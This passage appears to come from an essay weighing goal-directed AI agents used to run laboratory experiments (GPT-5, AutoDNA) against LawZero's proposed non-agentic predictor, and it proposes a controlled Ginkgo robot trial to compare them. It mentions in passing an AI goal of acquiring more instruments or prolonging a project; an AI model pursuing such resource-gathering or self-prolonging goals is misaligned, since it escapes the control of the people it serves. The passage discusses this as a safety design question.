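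GPT-5 and the AutoDNA agents are harder to classify because they pursued an assigned goal over many rounds, but some of what they did doesn't require a goal. For example, AutoDNA's idea of adding a detergent could have come from asking a predictor, one question at a time, which additives were likely to raise the yield. A separate program could then have tested the most promising ones.

Operating the equipment is a better reason to use an agent. AutoDNA's programming agent worked out that the tubes had to be closed during heating and found that its code had left out a reagent transfer. When two users needed the same heater, the agents moved one job to another machine. These steps require planning and keeping track of what has just happened. But the goal was to finish one user's procedure, which is very different from a goal of getting more instruments or prolonging the project.

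None of these laboratories used a predictor of the kind LawZero proposes, so their results can't show that one would do as well. Ginkgo could test this with its robots by splitting a run of 36,000 mixtures equally among a language-model agent, ordinary Bayesian optimisation and a predictor whose probabilities feed a readable selection rule. A small set of randomly chosen mixtures in each third would show how much of the improvement came from the robots. If the agent then found a much cheaper mixture than the other two methods, and did so again with a second protein, that would be the first good evidence that a system with goals has an advantage in choosing experiments.
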